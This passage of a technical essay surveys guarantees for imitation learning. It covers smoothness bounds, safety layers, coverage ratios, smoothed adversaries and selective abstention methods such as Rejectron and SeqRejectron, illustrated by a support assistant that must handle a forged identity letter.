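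Their results are for the hardest network of each size and don't establish whether typical networks are as hard. Still, large local errors occur in practice. When they trained a network on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable, the average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the type of function. As Berner and colleagues note, a polynomial in one variable with m coefficients can be recovered from only m exact samples. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves something similar for networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Within a suitable bounded set of parameters, the largest difference between two such networks is at most a constant times their difference at about twice as many points as they have parameters. Almost any choice of points works. But the constant determines how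 much errors at those points can grow elsewhere, so the result is useful only if the constant is moderate. The result also requires both policies to be networks of this kind, and there is no reason to believe that a support worker's policy is one.

Developers can instead enforce smoothness on the imitator. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers, the design behind current language models, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. The standard attention mechanism in transformers has no overall Lipschitz constant. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, against 39% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With a constant that large, the smoothness bound would require an average distance below about 10⁻²⁶⁵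 even in a one-dimensional problem.

That model's real sensitivity is probably much lower. Newhouse and colleagues calculate their bound by multiplying the worst cases for each layer, but they found that the model's internal values were far smaller than these worst cases allow. Computing the exact constant is intractable, so the developer can't use the lower figure in a guarantee. On a small image task, smoothness reduced performance much less. A network with a bound of 15 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619 and better withstood deliberate changes to the images.

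The bound also requires the worker's policy to be smooth, which nobody can enforce. People often change their behaviour sharply on purpose. "I am the account holder" and "I am not the account holder" differ by one word, and the worker should help after the first and refuse after the second. If distance is the number of words that differ, changing one word can change her policy by the maximum of one, so L = 1. The proof then relies on contexts within D/4, which is at most a quarter of a word. The only context that close is the chat itself, so the smoothness assumption adds nothing to the e/p bound.

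Forcing the imitator to be smooth can even make it worse. Suppose the worker approves every refund up to $500 and refuses every larger one. A smooth imitator's chance of approval must be nearly the same at $499 and $501, so it is wrong about half the time or more in at least one of these cases.

A better measure of distance might help. The company could describe each chat by the identity check result, the refund requested and a few other facts, and assume smoothness only among chats with the same identity check result. This seems a reasonable description of how many people decide. But somebody has to know which facts are decisive, and software must extract them from the chat. If the software classifies the forged letter as a passed identity check, the error still occurs, but at an earlier step. Some methods that ask for help rely on local generalization, a related assumption about nearby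 contexts.

### Limits built into the system

A developer can also limit harm without limiting the divergence. The company could program its reset tool to work only if the account database records a passed identity check. The assistant might still try to reset the password after the forged letter, but the attempt would always fail. This guarantee requires a reliable database and, unlike a bound on the divergence, a list of harmful acts, but it doesn't require smoothness or realizability.

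*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) applies the idea to imitators of human drivers by adding a *safety layer* that maps every action the network proposes into a set of safe actions. An action counts as safe if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, for example by braking hard, whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits.

Accelerations form a continuum, so the system can't check them all. It checks a finite sample and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps. Suppose an acceleration leaves a worst-case margin of 2 metres, and the Lipschitz constant is 4, meaning the margin changes by at most 4 metres per m/s². Then every acceleration within 0.5 m/s² of the one checked is also safe. The constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps the system looks ahead. If the car's dynamics can enlarge a difference between two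 states by 10% per step, the constant grows up to 117-fold over 50 steps, and the range each check covers shrinks by the same factor. If the dynamics are linear, the actions are planned in advance and the measure of danger is convex, the system only needs to check the corners of a region of actions.

Here the smoothness assumption applies to cars and roads, where physics gives it some support, and not to the driver's choices. The guarantee still depends on a correct model of the dynamics, on other drivers staying within the assumed limits and on a safe manoeuvre existing.

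Geiger and Straehle also show that the imitation error grows in proportion to the length of the drive if the imitator trains with the layer, but can grow with the square of the length if the developer adds the layer only after training. The error can grow faster in the second case because the layer's corrections lead to states from which the imitator never learned to continue. On recorded highway traffic, their system imitated drivers almost as well as versions without safety constraints. Human drivers sometimes take risks that the layer forbids, so the layer can make the imitator safer than the drivers it learned from, but also less like them.

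### Regions where a robot's policy works

Robots that learn from camera images usually lack an exact model of their surroundings. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) try to certify a region of states from which an imitator can perform its task at its best. A state belongs to the region if the target is in view and the image resembles those in the demonstrations. They score both properties with a function and show that it is Lipschitz if the image-processing network is Lipschitz.

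Nagumo proved in a 1942 paper that a system stays in a region if, at every point of the boundary, its velocity points inwards or along the boundary. When the robot approaches the boundary, a recovery controller keeps it inside by making the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies this condition. The argument assumes that the robot can move in any direction and that no new obstacle hides the target.

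On a real robot arm that sorted sweets, adding the recovery controller raised the success rate of two kinds of policy from 50–70% to 82–87%. With unfamiliar starting positions, pushes during the run or new objects nearby, the rate rose from 42–58% to 79–84%. The remaining failures show that staying in the region doesn't ensure success. One likely reason is that the region is defined without regard to whether the target can be grasped from the gripper's current position.

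In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) add a score for grasping and train a network to predict the lowest safety score in the rest of the run. They train it on about 500 simulated runs per task, about 40% of which failed. If the prediction for a proposed action is negative, the system adjusts the action step by step until the prediction is positive. Policies that succeeded in 20–25% of runs on their own succeeded with this system in all 200 simulated and 50 real runs for each of two tasks. By the 3/n rule, 50 real runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

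Ahmed and Begum limit the predictor's Lipschitz constant to 2.5, but this smooths only the prediction. A guarantee would also require the robot's true prospects to be smooth and the simulated runs to cover the states the robot meets. In an ablation test, the Lipschitz limit alone raised the share of successful recoveries from 20% to 35%. The further rise to 100% came from training the predictor to slope clearly towards the demonstrated actions.

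They call their guarantee empirical rather than formal. It applies to objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. The simulator predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

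## What follows if training covers the contexts met in deployment?

A developer can assume that no context is much more common in deployment than in training, rather than assuming that policies are smooth. If ν(x) is the probability of context x in deployment and ρ(x) is its probability in training, the coverage ratio, C, is the largest value of ν(x)/ρ(x) over all contexts.

If the divergence averages e over the training distribution, its average in deployment is

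Σₓ ν(x) KL(x) = Σₓ [ν(x)/ρ(x)] × ρ(x) KL(x) ≤ C × Σₓ ρ(x) KL(x) = Ce

No term is negative, so replacing every ratio with C cannot lower the sum. The same argument works for the total variation distance and for the imitator's error rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance in deployment is at most √(Ce/2). If e is 0.0002 nats, this bound is 0.01 for C = 1 and 0.1 for C = 100.

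If a fraudster always sends one message, which has probability p in training, that message is 1/p times as common in deployment as in training. C is then 1/p, and the bound is e/p, the same as the limit for a single context. When deployment matches training, C is 1 and the bound is the ordinary average guarantee. For values of C in between, the worst deployment distribution puts all its weight on the fraction 1/C of training contexts where the imitator does worst. A guarantee for C = 100 therefore limits the average error over the worst 1% of training contexts.

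### A softer measure

C depends entirely on the worst-covered context, even if that context is rare in deployment too. The chi-squared version uses an average instead. Let w(x) be the ratio ν(x)/ρ(x), and let D(x) be a distance that never exceeds one, such as total variation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_ν[D] = E_ρ[wD] ≤ √(E_ρ[w²] × E_ρ[D²])

Since D is at most one, D² is at most D. Writing a for the average distance in training gives

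E_ν[D] ≤ √((1 + χ²)a)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the training average of (w − 1)². The factor 1 + χ² equals the average of w over deployment contexts, so it never exceeds C.

Suppose one kind of chat has a probability of one in a billion in training and one in 100,000 in deployment, and the probabilities of other chats hardly change. Then C is 10,000, while 1 + χ² is only about 1.1. If a is 0.0001, the bound Ca is 1, which guarantees nothing, but the chi-squared bound is about 0.01. The drawback of the chi-squared bound is that it takes a square root, so even if nothing changes between training and deployment, it is 0.01, a hundred times the true average.

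### A rare emergency

Suppose 0.01% of the recorded chats are emergencies in which a thief is using the customer's account, and the worker always freezes the account. After a wave of break-ins, emergencies make up 1% of the assistant's chats, but the mix of chats within emergencies and within other chats stays the same, so C is 100. The company could raise emergencies to 1% of the training data. The table compares the results with and without this change, for an average divergence of 0.0002 nats in training.

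| | Emergencies are 0.01% of training | Emergencies are 1% of training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | 100 | 1 |
| Average divergence in deployment, at most | 0.02 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| Average divergence in emergencies, at most | 2 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Chance of not freezing the account, at most | 86% | 2% |
| Such failures in 100,000 deployment chats, at most | 865 | 20 |

The improvement depends on reaching the same average divergence on the new mix. The company has three million recorded chats, of which 300 are emergencies, so it would need about 30,000 more emergencies. Copying each of the 300 a hundred times would give emergencies the same weight in the training loss, but the assistant might then memorise those chats and still do badly in a new emergency.

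### Adversaries with limited control

A *smoothed adversary* chooses a distribution of contexts instead of a single context, and the context is then drawn at random from it. No context may be more than 1/σ times as likely under this distribution as under a fixed base distribution. If the base is the training distribution, 1/σ is the coverage ratio. When σ = 1, the adversary must use the base distribution, and as σ approaches zero, he can pick almost any context. He can choose a new distribution each round based on what has happened so far. A fraudster is in roughly this position if he tells accomplices what to ask for but each words the request in their own way.

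For example, suppose the worker approves refunds up to a fixed limit, and the assistant has to learn that limit by seeing what she would have done after each request. An adversary who can pick exact amounts always asks for one in the middle of the range where the limit could still lie. Whether the assistant guesses that she would approve or refuse, some limit consistent with the earlier answers makes the guess wrong. If amounts can be divided endlessly, the assistant may be wrong every time. Now suppose the base distribution is uniform and σ is 0.01. Once the assistant has narrowed the limit down to 0.01% of the full range, at most 1% of the adversary's requests can fall in that remaining range.

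*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) showed that learning against a smoothed adversary can be nearly as easy as learning from a fixed distribution. *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty, 2023) extended the idea to the log loss. If the learner knows the base distribution, its total excess loss over T rounds grows at most like d ln(T/σ), where d is the VC dimension of the class of policies. The proof relies on the fact that a smoothed adversary has little more power than someone who must choose from a random list. With σ = 0.01, a list of 1,000 contexts drawn from the base distribution can be matched to the adversary's choice so that the list contains that choice with probability 99.996%. The learner can therefore prepare for such lists in advance.

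Not knowing the base distribution makes the problem much harder. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, assume realizability and prove a bound that grows like √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. For some classes of policies, no method can do much better. If d = 10, σ = 0.01 and there are a million rounds, the bounds on total excess loss are about 184 nats with a known base and 32,000 nats with an unknown one, ignoring constants and the second bound's logarithmic factors. That is 0.0002 and 0.03 nats per round. A large archive of customer messages could therefore be valuable even without the worker's replies.

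The methods of Liu and Roy mix a small uniform probability into every policy to keep the log loss finite. With a mixing weight of 1% and two possible actions, each action gets a probability of at least about 0.5%. This is harmless in a forecast, but an assistant that sampled its actions from these probabilities would sometimes do things the worker never does.

The limit on the adversary can be somewhat looser. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) uses measures such as the chi-squared divergence, which allow very high ratios if they are rare enough. The measure's penalty on a ratio must grow faster than the ratio itself, which rules out total variation distance. If 99% of chats are ordinary and 1% contain the forged letter, the distribution is within 0.01 of the original in total variation, yet the assistant may fail on every letter even if it handles ordinary chats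 well.

A fraudster who can paste the same letter into every chat violates the smoothness assumption. If the letter appears in one chat in a million under the base distribution, then with σ = 0.01 it can appear in at most one chat in 10,000. The assumption suits a changing mix of customers better than an attacker who fully controls his text.

### Training for the worst mixture

*Distributionally robust* training minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. In the common group version, which *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes, the set contains every mixture of predefined groups. The loss is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group, so training concentrates on that group. If the average divergence is at most e in each group, it is at most e for every mixture. A company could treat refunds, passwords and emergencies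 as groups. This would protect it against any change in their proportions, but not against a change in the wording within a group.

The raw loss is a poor guide to which group needs more training, because it includes the demonstrator's own unpredictability. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two groups of robot demonstrations. In the first, the imitator's loss is 0.90, and the demonstrations are so noisy that no policy can get it lower. In the second, the imitator's loss is 0.60 but could fall to 0.20. Training on the worst raw loss puts all the weight on the first group, even though only the second can improve.

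Their remedy is to train a small reference model on an equal mixture of the groups, then give more weight to groups where a second small model does worse than the reference. They then train larger models with these weights. On 9,500 real robot episodes, this raised the average success rate from 68.4% with equal weights to 76.2%, and the rate in the worst group from 51.4% to 68.5%. Without the reference model, the worst group's rate was 14.3 points lower. However, the reference is only a substitute for the demonstrator's unknown entropy, so if both small models fail at something learnable, the method treats it as noise.

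Other evidence is less favourable. *Re-Mix* (2024), an earlier method for robot data, notes that models trained directly on the worst-case loss often do worse overall. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), outliers tend to dominate the worst case, so one existing method discards some of the examples with the highest loss. Discarding them could be dangerous for an imitator, since a real emergency may look like an outlier.

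*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the broadest comparison, tested 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. Robust methods improved accuracy in the worst group for some kinds of shift but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy could lower other measures, such as worst-case precision. In most of the data sets with labelled groups, the smallest group made up between 0.2% and 9% of the training data, so success on these groups is weak evidence about how a system will handle a message that appears once in a million chats.

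### Another meaning of coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al.) uses "coverage" to describe a model's replies, not the contexts it meets. All contexts come from one distribution, and a model has good coverage if it gives enough probability to the good replies in its training data. This matters when a developer samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1% of the model's replies are good, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one good reply.

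Cross-entropy loss can be a poor predictor of how well a model does when the developer keeps the best of many replies. In the graph-reasoning experiments, some models with a lower loss did worse in this setting. One reason is that a single rare action missing from the records can make the KL divergence infinite, even if the imitator gives every other action at least its true probability.

A prediction based on KL divergence can also greatly overestimate how many draws best-of-N selection needs. If the divergence over a whole reply is 1 nat, the predicted number of draws needed to come within 10% of the best success rate is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. If replies twice as long have twice the divergence, the prediction rises to 485 million. But Chen and colleagues prove that, under realizability, coverage can improve with more data at a rate that depends little on length. In their experiments, best-of-N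 selection still worked on long sequences.

Good coverage in this sense doesn't guarantee safety, because it doesn't limit the probability of replies the worker would never send. Suppose she always gives the same reply, and the model gives that reply 1% of the time and a harmful one 99% of the time. The model still has perfect coverage for any N above 100. Safety then depends on the score used to select the reply.

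### Opponents who avoid the demonstrator's strengths

If the worker catches every forged letter, fraudsters may stop sending them to her. Her records will then contain very few forged letters, so the assistant will have little chance to learn about them.

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that this problem can make imitation fail in games. Their demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The aim is to learn policies that no opponent can exploit. Imitation can still fail at this if the records cover every state that a rational opponent would bring about when playing against the demonstrator.

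Their counterexample has three states. In the first, the opponent chooses between a second state, where nobody wins anything, and a third, where the players each show heads or tails. In the third state, the demonstrator loses a point if the coins differ, wins a point if both are tails, and wins slightly more, say 1.2 points, if both are heads. The demonstrator shows heads 47.6% of the time, which wins an average of 0.048 points a round whatever the opponent does. A rational opponent therefore always chooses the second state.

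The records never include the third state, so an imitator could match the demonstrator everywhere else and always show heads there. An opponent who goes to the third state and always shows tails then wins a point every round, though this strategy would be irrational against the demonstrator. The coverage ratio is finite if it includes only opponents who respond rationally to the demonstrator, but infinite if it also includes opponents who respond to other policies, such as the imitator's.

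C_max denotes this wider ratio. Freihaut and colleagues prove that in some games, any method that learns only from fixed records needs a number of demonstrations proportional to C_max/ε² to get within ε of an equilibrium. In their construction, the learner must distinguish two versions of the third state whose values differ by about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² visits. If one recorded game in 1,000 reaches that state, the learner needs about 1,000 times as many games as visits. If C_max is infinite, then in some games of H steps the players can still gain at least (H − 1)/60 by deviating, however much data the learner has. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) had already shown that behaviour cloning succeeds with about C_max²/ε² demonstrations, so behaviour cloning's dependence on ε is the best possible.

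Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, confirm that an imitator can be highly exploitable if some states never occur, even when it visits the same states and takes the same actions exactly as often as the demonstrator, so the problem isn't a lack of data. They also find, however, that a small average error is enough if each player's recorded policy is the best one for that player whatever the others do, because nobody then gains by leaving the recorded states. This condition might hold for honest customers who only want their problem solved, but it doesn't hold for a fraudster, who behaves honestly with a careful worker and dishonestly with a careless assistant.

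### New contexts and unknown ratios

The main objection to coverage bounds is that deployment always brings new contexts, and a single context that never occurs in training makes C infinite. Finite ratios can also be very large when contexts have many features. Suppose a chat has 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each is "yes" 50% of the time in training and 60% in deployment. A chat with 100 yeses is then about 83 million (1.2¹⁰⁰) times as likely in deployment as in training. The average ratio, which the chi-squared bound uses, is only about 50.

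Ratios are also hard to measure. If a context is missing from the records, the company can't tell whether it is rare in training or impossible. Freihaut and colleagues found C_max hard to calculate even in simple grid worlds, and Bergerault and colleagues call such coefficients intractable in general games.

A company can handle a small share of new contexts by counting them all as failures. If contexts with a ratio above K make up a share β of deployment, the average distance there is at most

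Ka + β

Suppose 0.1% of next year's chats are new and the others are at most ten times as common as before. If a is 0.0001, the average distance is at most 0.002, even though C is infinite. This is a good bound for ordinary customers, but a fraudster can send only new messages, which makes β equal to one.

Another reply is to measure coverage by features. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. It measures coverage with a coefficient closely related to the leverage score. In the service-credit example, a customer with both downtime and a lost file had an infinite coverage ratio but a leverage of 1,001. The features must be detailed enough to express the demonstrator's policy and the workings of the game, but leave out irrelevant detail. Features that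 are the same in every state give the lowest possible coefficient, 1, but contain no information about how to act.

The most direct response is to collect the missing contexts. If a share λ of the training data comes from some distribution, no context can be more than 1/λ times as likely under that distribution as in training. So if a fifth of the data consists of last month's customer messages with the worker's replies, the coverage ratio for last month's mix is at most 5, and nobody has to estimate any probabilities. Labelling the contexts the imitator itself reaches, as in DAgger, can serve the same purpose. Colleagues could play the customers in emergencies too rare to wait for, though staged emergencies may differ from real ones.

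Freihaut and colleagues make this search systematic. For each state and step, their algorithm learns a policy for reaching that state while the demonstrator plays the other side. It then uses these policies to collect demonstrations. For states that some policy can reach with more than a small chosen probability, the resulting coverage ratio is at most 2SAH, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The algorithm disregards the remaining states. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, the ratio is at most 10,000.

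They tested the method on a race between two players on a three-by-three grid, which has 72 states. Behaviour cloning remained exploitable no matter how many demonstrations it had, while their algorithm became steadily less exploitable with more queries. A support desk has far too many possible chats for such a search, and someone would have to conduct the dangerous ones safely. The assistant could still decline to act in contexts that nobody has collected, if it can recognise them.

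## Can an imitator decline the contexts its demonstrations do not settle?

An imitator can recognise many of the contexts its demonstrations do not settle by comparing the policies that fit those demonstrations. If all of these policies choose the same action in a new context, and the demonstrator's policy is among them, that action must be hers. If the policies disagree, the demonstrations don't settle what she would do, and the imitator can abstain. Prediction with the option to abstain is called *selective prediction*.

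### Acting only where all fitting policies agree

Suppose the worker approves a refund if the amount lies between two fixed limits and refuses it otherwise. The assistant is given the form of this policy but not the limits. In the records, the approved amounts run from $35 to $240, and the nearest refusals are at $12 and $330. Under every pair of limits that fits these records, she approves any amount from $35 to $240 and refuses any amount of $12 or less, or of $330 or more. The assistant acts on those amounts and abstains in the two gaps between them, so it makes no errors even if a fraudster chooses the amount.

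The assistant rarely needs to abstain on ordinary requests. Suppose 1,000 amounts are recorded and a new one comes from the same distribution. The new amount falls in a gap only if, among all 1,001, it is the smallest or largest approved amount, or the closest refused amount below or above the approved ones. Each of the 1,001 amounts is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance is at most 4 in 1,001, or about 0.4%.

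But suppose the records contain only refusals. The worker might still approve amounts in some narrow range between two recorded amounts, and a new amount might lie in that range, so the assistant must abstain on every amount that isn't already in the records. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that the rule can make a system abstain on every new input, even if nothing has changed since training.

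The forged letter raises the same difficulty. The assistant abstains after the letter only if its candidates include a worker who makes an exception for that message. If the candidates include such a worker for every possible message, they include one for each ordinary message missing from the records, so the assistant would decline nearly every chat. If the developers leave such workers out, the assistant acts more often, but it may be wrong about a real worker who does make exceptions.

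### The price of never being wrong

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for abstaining when the probabilities are known. The system should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains. If a wrongful password reset costs $500 and a handover costs $5, the assistant should hand over when its chance of error exceeds 1%. In practice, it can only use its own estimate of that chance. The assistant fooled by the forged letter gives the reset a probability of 99.9999%, so it would go ahead.

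Later researchers sought guarantees that don't rely on such estimates. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learner reliable if its answers are never wrong, although it may say "I don't know". A learner that always says "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required a learner to be useful, meaning that it seldom says "I don't know" on inputs like those in training. Their method achieves both, but it needs a teacher who breaks a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches them one at a time. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed how much accuracy a classifier can gain by answering fewer inputs when the labels contain no noise.

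In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) let an adversary choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, so the aim is to limit how often the learner outputs "I don't know".

With finitely many candidates and no noise, the learner can answer whenever all remaining candidates agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one candidate. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is also there. With 20 regulars, there are 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The bar's owner, trying to predict whether there will be a fight, therefore says "I don't know" at most 379 times, even though the regulars can form over a million different groups.

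Other simple rules take far longer to learn. Suppose a worker approves a claim only if the customer has ticked certain boxes on a 40-box form, and the assistant doesn't know which boxes matter. If the boxes are divided into 20 pairs, about a million possible forms have exactly one tick in each pair. The worker might require exactly the boxes ticked on any one of these forms, in which case she would refuse all the others. Seeing her refuse one form therefore leaves the rest undecided, and the assistant may have to say "I don't know" about a million times. If it were allowed to be wrong, it could guess "refuse" whenever it was unsure and would make at most 41 mistakes.

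If a demonstrator varies her actions, the learner has to decline more often, even in a single context. To estimate her chance of approving one kind of refund to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, Li and colleagues' method outputs "I don't know" about 18,400 times. For a refund policy with two unknown limits, an adversary can keep choosing amounts in a range that the demonstrations have not settled. If amounts can be divided endlessly, the learner may never stop answering "I don't know".

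Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make a limited number of mistakes to abstain less often. Accepting a small error rate also makes it possible to learn from fixed records when new requests come from anywhere.

### Rejecting requests after seeing them

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposed the model that most later work uses. The learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution, ρ, and unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution, ν. It may abstain on only a small share of inputs from ρ and act wrongly on only a small share of inputs from ν. The two distributions may not overlap at all, so the coverage ratio can be infinite. But the demonstrator's policy must be the same under both distributions, and the guarantee sets no fixed limit on how often the learner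 abstains under ν.

In the refund example with no recorded approvals, the company can use the new, unlabelled requests to avoid making the assistant abstain everywhere. It counts how many of them fall in each gap between neighbouring recorded amounts. The assistant abstains on any gap with more than, say, 50 and refuses all other requests. Because no recorded amount was approved, any range the worker approves lies within a single gap, so the assistant wrongly refuses at most 50 requests.

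The general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier, h, on the records. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on every record but disagrees with it on as many new requests as possible. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the new requests, the algorithm rejects every input on which they disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining requests and stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than that share.

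When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the accepted requests. The worker's own policy also agrees with h on every record, so if h were wrong more often, her policy would be one of the classifiers the search is looking for, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm also rarely abstains on ordinary requests. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new requests, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is therefore defined by few classifiers, and since it also contains no recorded request, it probably contains little of ρ.

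A smaller ε means fewer errors but more abstention. The bound on the abstention rate grows like d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension and n is both the number of records and the number of new requests. The best balance makes both rates about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. For refund limits, d is 2. With a million records and a million new requests, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee with 95% confidence that the assistant acts wrongly on at most 0.9% of the new requests.

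This holds even if a fraudster knows the records, the trained classifier and the algorithm's code, and replaces any of the new requests with his own. He also can't make the assistant turn away many honest customers, because the requests that he leaves alone but the assistant declines also make up at most 0.9% of the total.

If a company fixes its abstention rule in advance, a fraudster can look for one mistake that the rule lets through and repeat it until nearly every request is an error. Rejectron rejects a mistake that is repeated often enough. If one wrongly approved amount makes up 5% of requests, the worker's policy disagrees with h on at least that 5%, and the algorithm can't stop until it has rejected the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm, which chooses what to reject without using the training labels, on handwritten letters that included many copies of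 images a classifier got wrong. The algorithm kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly the repeated images.

The check protects against repeated forgeries, but a single forged letter among a million requests may still succeed. The company must also collect the requests before it acts on any. It could hold refunds until the evening, but a customer locked out of an account expects an answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some systems could run the check afterwards, for instance once a day on images a filter has already let through.

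### Why a changed mix costs more data

When the distribution doesn't change, the error rate of ordinary learning shrinks like d/n, much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable in their model. For some classes and distributions, the sum of the error and abstention rates is at least a constant times √(d/n) for any learner, even one that knows ν exactly.

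For example, suppose there are a million equally common kinds of request, and the company has a million records. About 37% of the kinds don't appear in the records. Next year's customers send only 1,000 of the kinds, equally often, and the worker makes an exception for one of these that is missing from the records. If the assistant acts on every kind, it is wrong in 0.1% of next year's requests. If it abstains on the missing kinds that these customers send, about 370 of them, it would also abstain on about 370 in every million requests from the old mix, where acting on every kind would cause only one error per million requests.

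Kalai and Kanade get back the faster rate by giving abstention a price instead of limiting it separately. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost α. Their algorithm chooses when to abstain so as to minimise the worst total cost over all policies that fit the records. The expected cost per request is then at most

α × TV(ρ, ν) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, an abstention counts as a loss of 0.05, and the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.1. With d = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the expected loss is at most 0.0051, nearly all of it from abstention. This bound suits refunds, where the company can put a price on both errors and abstentions. It is less useful for acts that cannot be undone, because it limits only the average loss.

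Computation is another obstacle. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that earlier algorithms rely on a search that is intractable even for very simple classes, such as rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The paper gives faster algorithms for several classes, including decision trees, but these assume that the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, which customer messages do not.

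### Stopping partway through a task

Rejectron treats every request separately. But in a conversation or a drive, each action affects the contexts that follow, and the environment may respond in new ways, as when customers see a redesigned login page. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to such tasks with an algorithm called SeqRejectron.

The learner has m demonstrations from the training environment that include the demonstrator's actions, and n records of the same demonstrator in the new environment that show the states she passed through but not her actions. For example, a company might have steering data from its cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another. The imitator should seldom stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it should do almost as well as the demonstrator until it stops.

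The algorithm picks a base policy that matches every demonstration, then a committee of other policies, called *validators*, that match them all too. The imitator follows the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops before the first action where any validator would act differently.

If every policy that matches the demonstrations were a validator, the imitator would again abstain almost constantly, so the committee must be small. But it must also stop the imitator in time, which it does if it always disagrees with the base policy no later than the demonstrator's own policy would. Her policy could be any that matches the demonstrations, so for each such policy, the committee must meet this condition on nearly all trajectories.

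Goel and colleagues prove that small committees are enough. If K + 1 policies are drawn independently from any mixture of the matching policies, each is equally likely to be the only one that disagrees with the base policy first on a given trajectory, so the chance that a particular one disagrees before the other K is at most 1/(K + 1). A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that a single random way of choosing K validators achieves this bound against every matching policy. A committee of 100 validators chosen this way is late on fewer than 1% of the recorded trajectories on average, regardless of the length of the task or the number of candidate policies.

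### The guarantee and a worked example

Let N be the number of candidate policies, R the most that a whole trajectory can cost, δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and η a tolerance that the developer chooses. The algorithm draws k = ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ committees of up to ⌈2/η⌉ validators each and uses them all, because any one committee might be a poor one. Define

Z = (k⌈2/η⌉ + 1) ln N + ln(5/δ)

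If the demonstrator never varies her actions and her policy is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

stopping rate in the training environment ≤ Z/m

extra cost in the new environment ≤ R × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

The second bound leaves out a small allowance for numerical error in choosing the committees.

The first bound holds because the imitator stops only if the base policy or a validator departs from the demonstrator. These policies all match every demonstration, so the argument that bounds departures in behaviour cloning applies here too. The second bound holds because extra cost arises only if the base policy departs from the demonstrator before the imitator stops, and the committee prevents this on all but a small share of trajectories.

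A corollary sets m = n and η = √(6k ln N/n), which bounds both the stopping rate and the extra cost as a share of R by 6η. Suppose δ is 0.05 and there are about 485 million candidate policies, so ln N is 20. Then k is 7 and 6k ln N is 840. For a bound of 6%, η must be 0.01, so n must be 840/0.0001, which means 8.4 million trajectories with actions and another 8.4 million without.

Loose constants account for some of this. With η = 0.02, the theorem itself gives the same 6% with about 1.9 million trajectories of each kind. When the environment stays the same, the guarantee for whole trajectories needs only about 380 demonstrations to keep departures from the demonstrator below 6%. Allowing for an arbitrary change in the environment therefore takes several thousand times as much data. The slower rate is again unavoidable, because the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues already applies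 to single-step tasks.

Realizability matters here too. If even the best candidate differs from the demonstrator in a fraction Δ of trajectories, a modified algorithm can limit the stopping rate and the extra loss only to the order of √Δ. A mismatch in 1% of trajectories therefore raises the bounds to 10% or more.

### Demonstrators who vary their actions

If the demonstrator varies her actions, two policies can differ slightly in every context without clearly disagreeing in any. In that case, SeqRejectron keeps a running total for each validator. At every step, it adds the squared Hellinger distance between the validator's and the base policy's action probabilities, and it stops once any total exceeds a threshold θ.

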